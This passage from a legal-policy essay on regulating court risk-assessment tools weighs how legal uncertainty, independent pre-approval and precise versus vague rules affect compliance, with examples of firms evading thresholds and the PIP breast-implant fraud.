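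Uncertainty can also benefit companies that do little to comply. Hacker and colleagues report that some companies deliberately postponed compliance until authorities could enforce the rules. One company complained that those who took the law seriously were at a disadvantage. Some customers added contract clauses requiring a product to meet all present and future laws that might apply. A court buying a risk score could include such a clause and believe it had dealt with the problem, even though neither it nor the seller knew what the law required.

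Lawmakers could shift the burden of uncertainty to the company without a permanent ban by prohibiting each tool until an independent body has found that it works and does not discriminate. This would resemble Fair Trials' first safeguard. It seems fairer than leaving the burden with defendants, because the company chose to enter the market and can test its product. But the independent body would need definite criteria, or it would face the same uncertainty as the courts.

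### Do precise rules invite box-ticking?

People who defend open terms often worry that companies will follow the letter of a precise rule and ignore its purpose. Suppose a second judge had to review every detention of a defendant with a score of seven or more. The company could adjust its scale so that most sevens became sixes, and courts that wanted to save time might prefer the new version. A duty to review every detention in which the score had a substantial influence would be harder to evade this way, but also harder to enforce, because a judge could deny that the score had influenced him.

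Vague rules can also lead to box-ticking, because a company that decides what "appropriate" means can write a short list of easy steps and complete them all. Smuha and colleagues feared that self-assessment under the 2021 draft would become a "tick box" exercise, even though the draft had few precise thresholds. They doubted that an average provider had the expertise to judge effects on fundamental rights, and thought it might give more weight to its economic interests.

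An outside check makes this harder but guarantees little. Smuha and colleagues cite the French company PIP, which sold more than 400,000 breast implants made with cheap industrial silicone. The implants carried the CE mark, and Europe's system of outside assessment failed to detect the fraud for years. Assessors who mainly examine documents can miss a dangerous product even when the rules are clear.

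The kind of precision matters more than the amount. A rule that requires judges to find planted errors is harder to satisfy with a formality than one that requires two hours of training. Lawmakers could also combine a precise minimum with the general duty, so that a court that had held the training would still have to show that its oversight was effective. This would work only if meeting the minimum did not create a presumption that the court had fulfilled the general duty.
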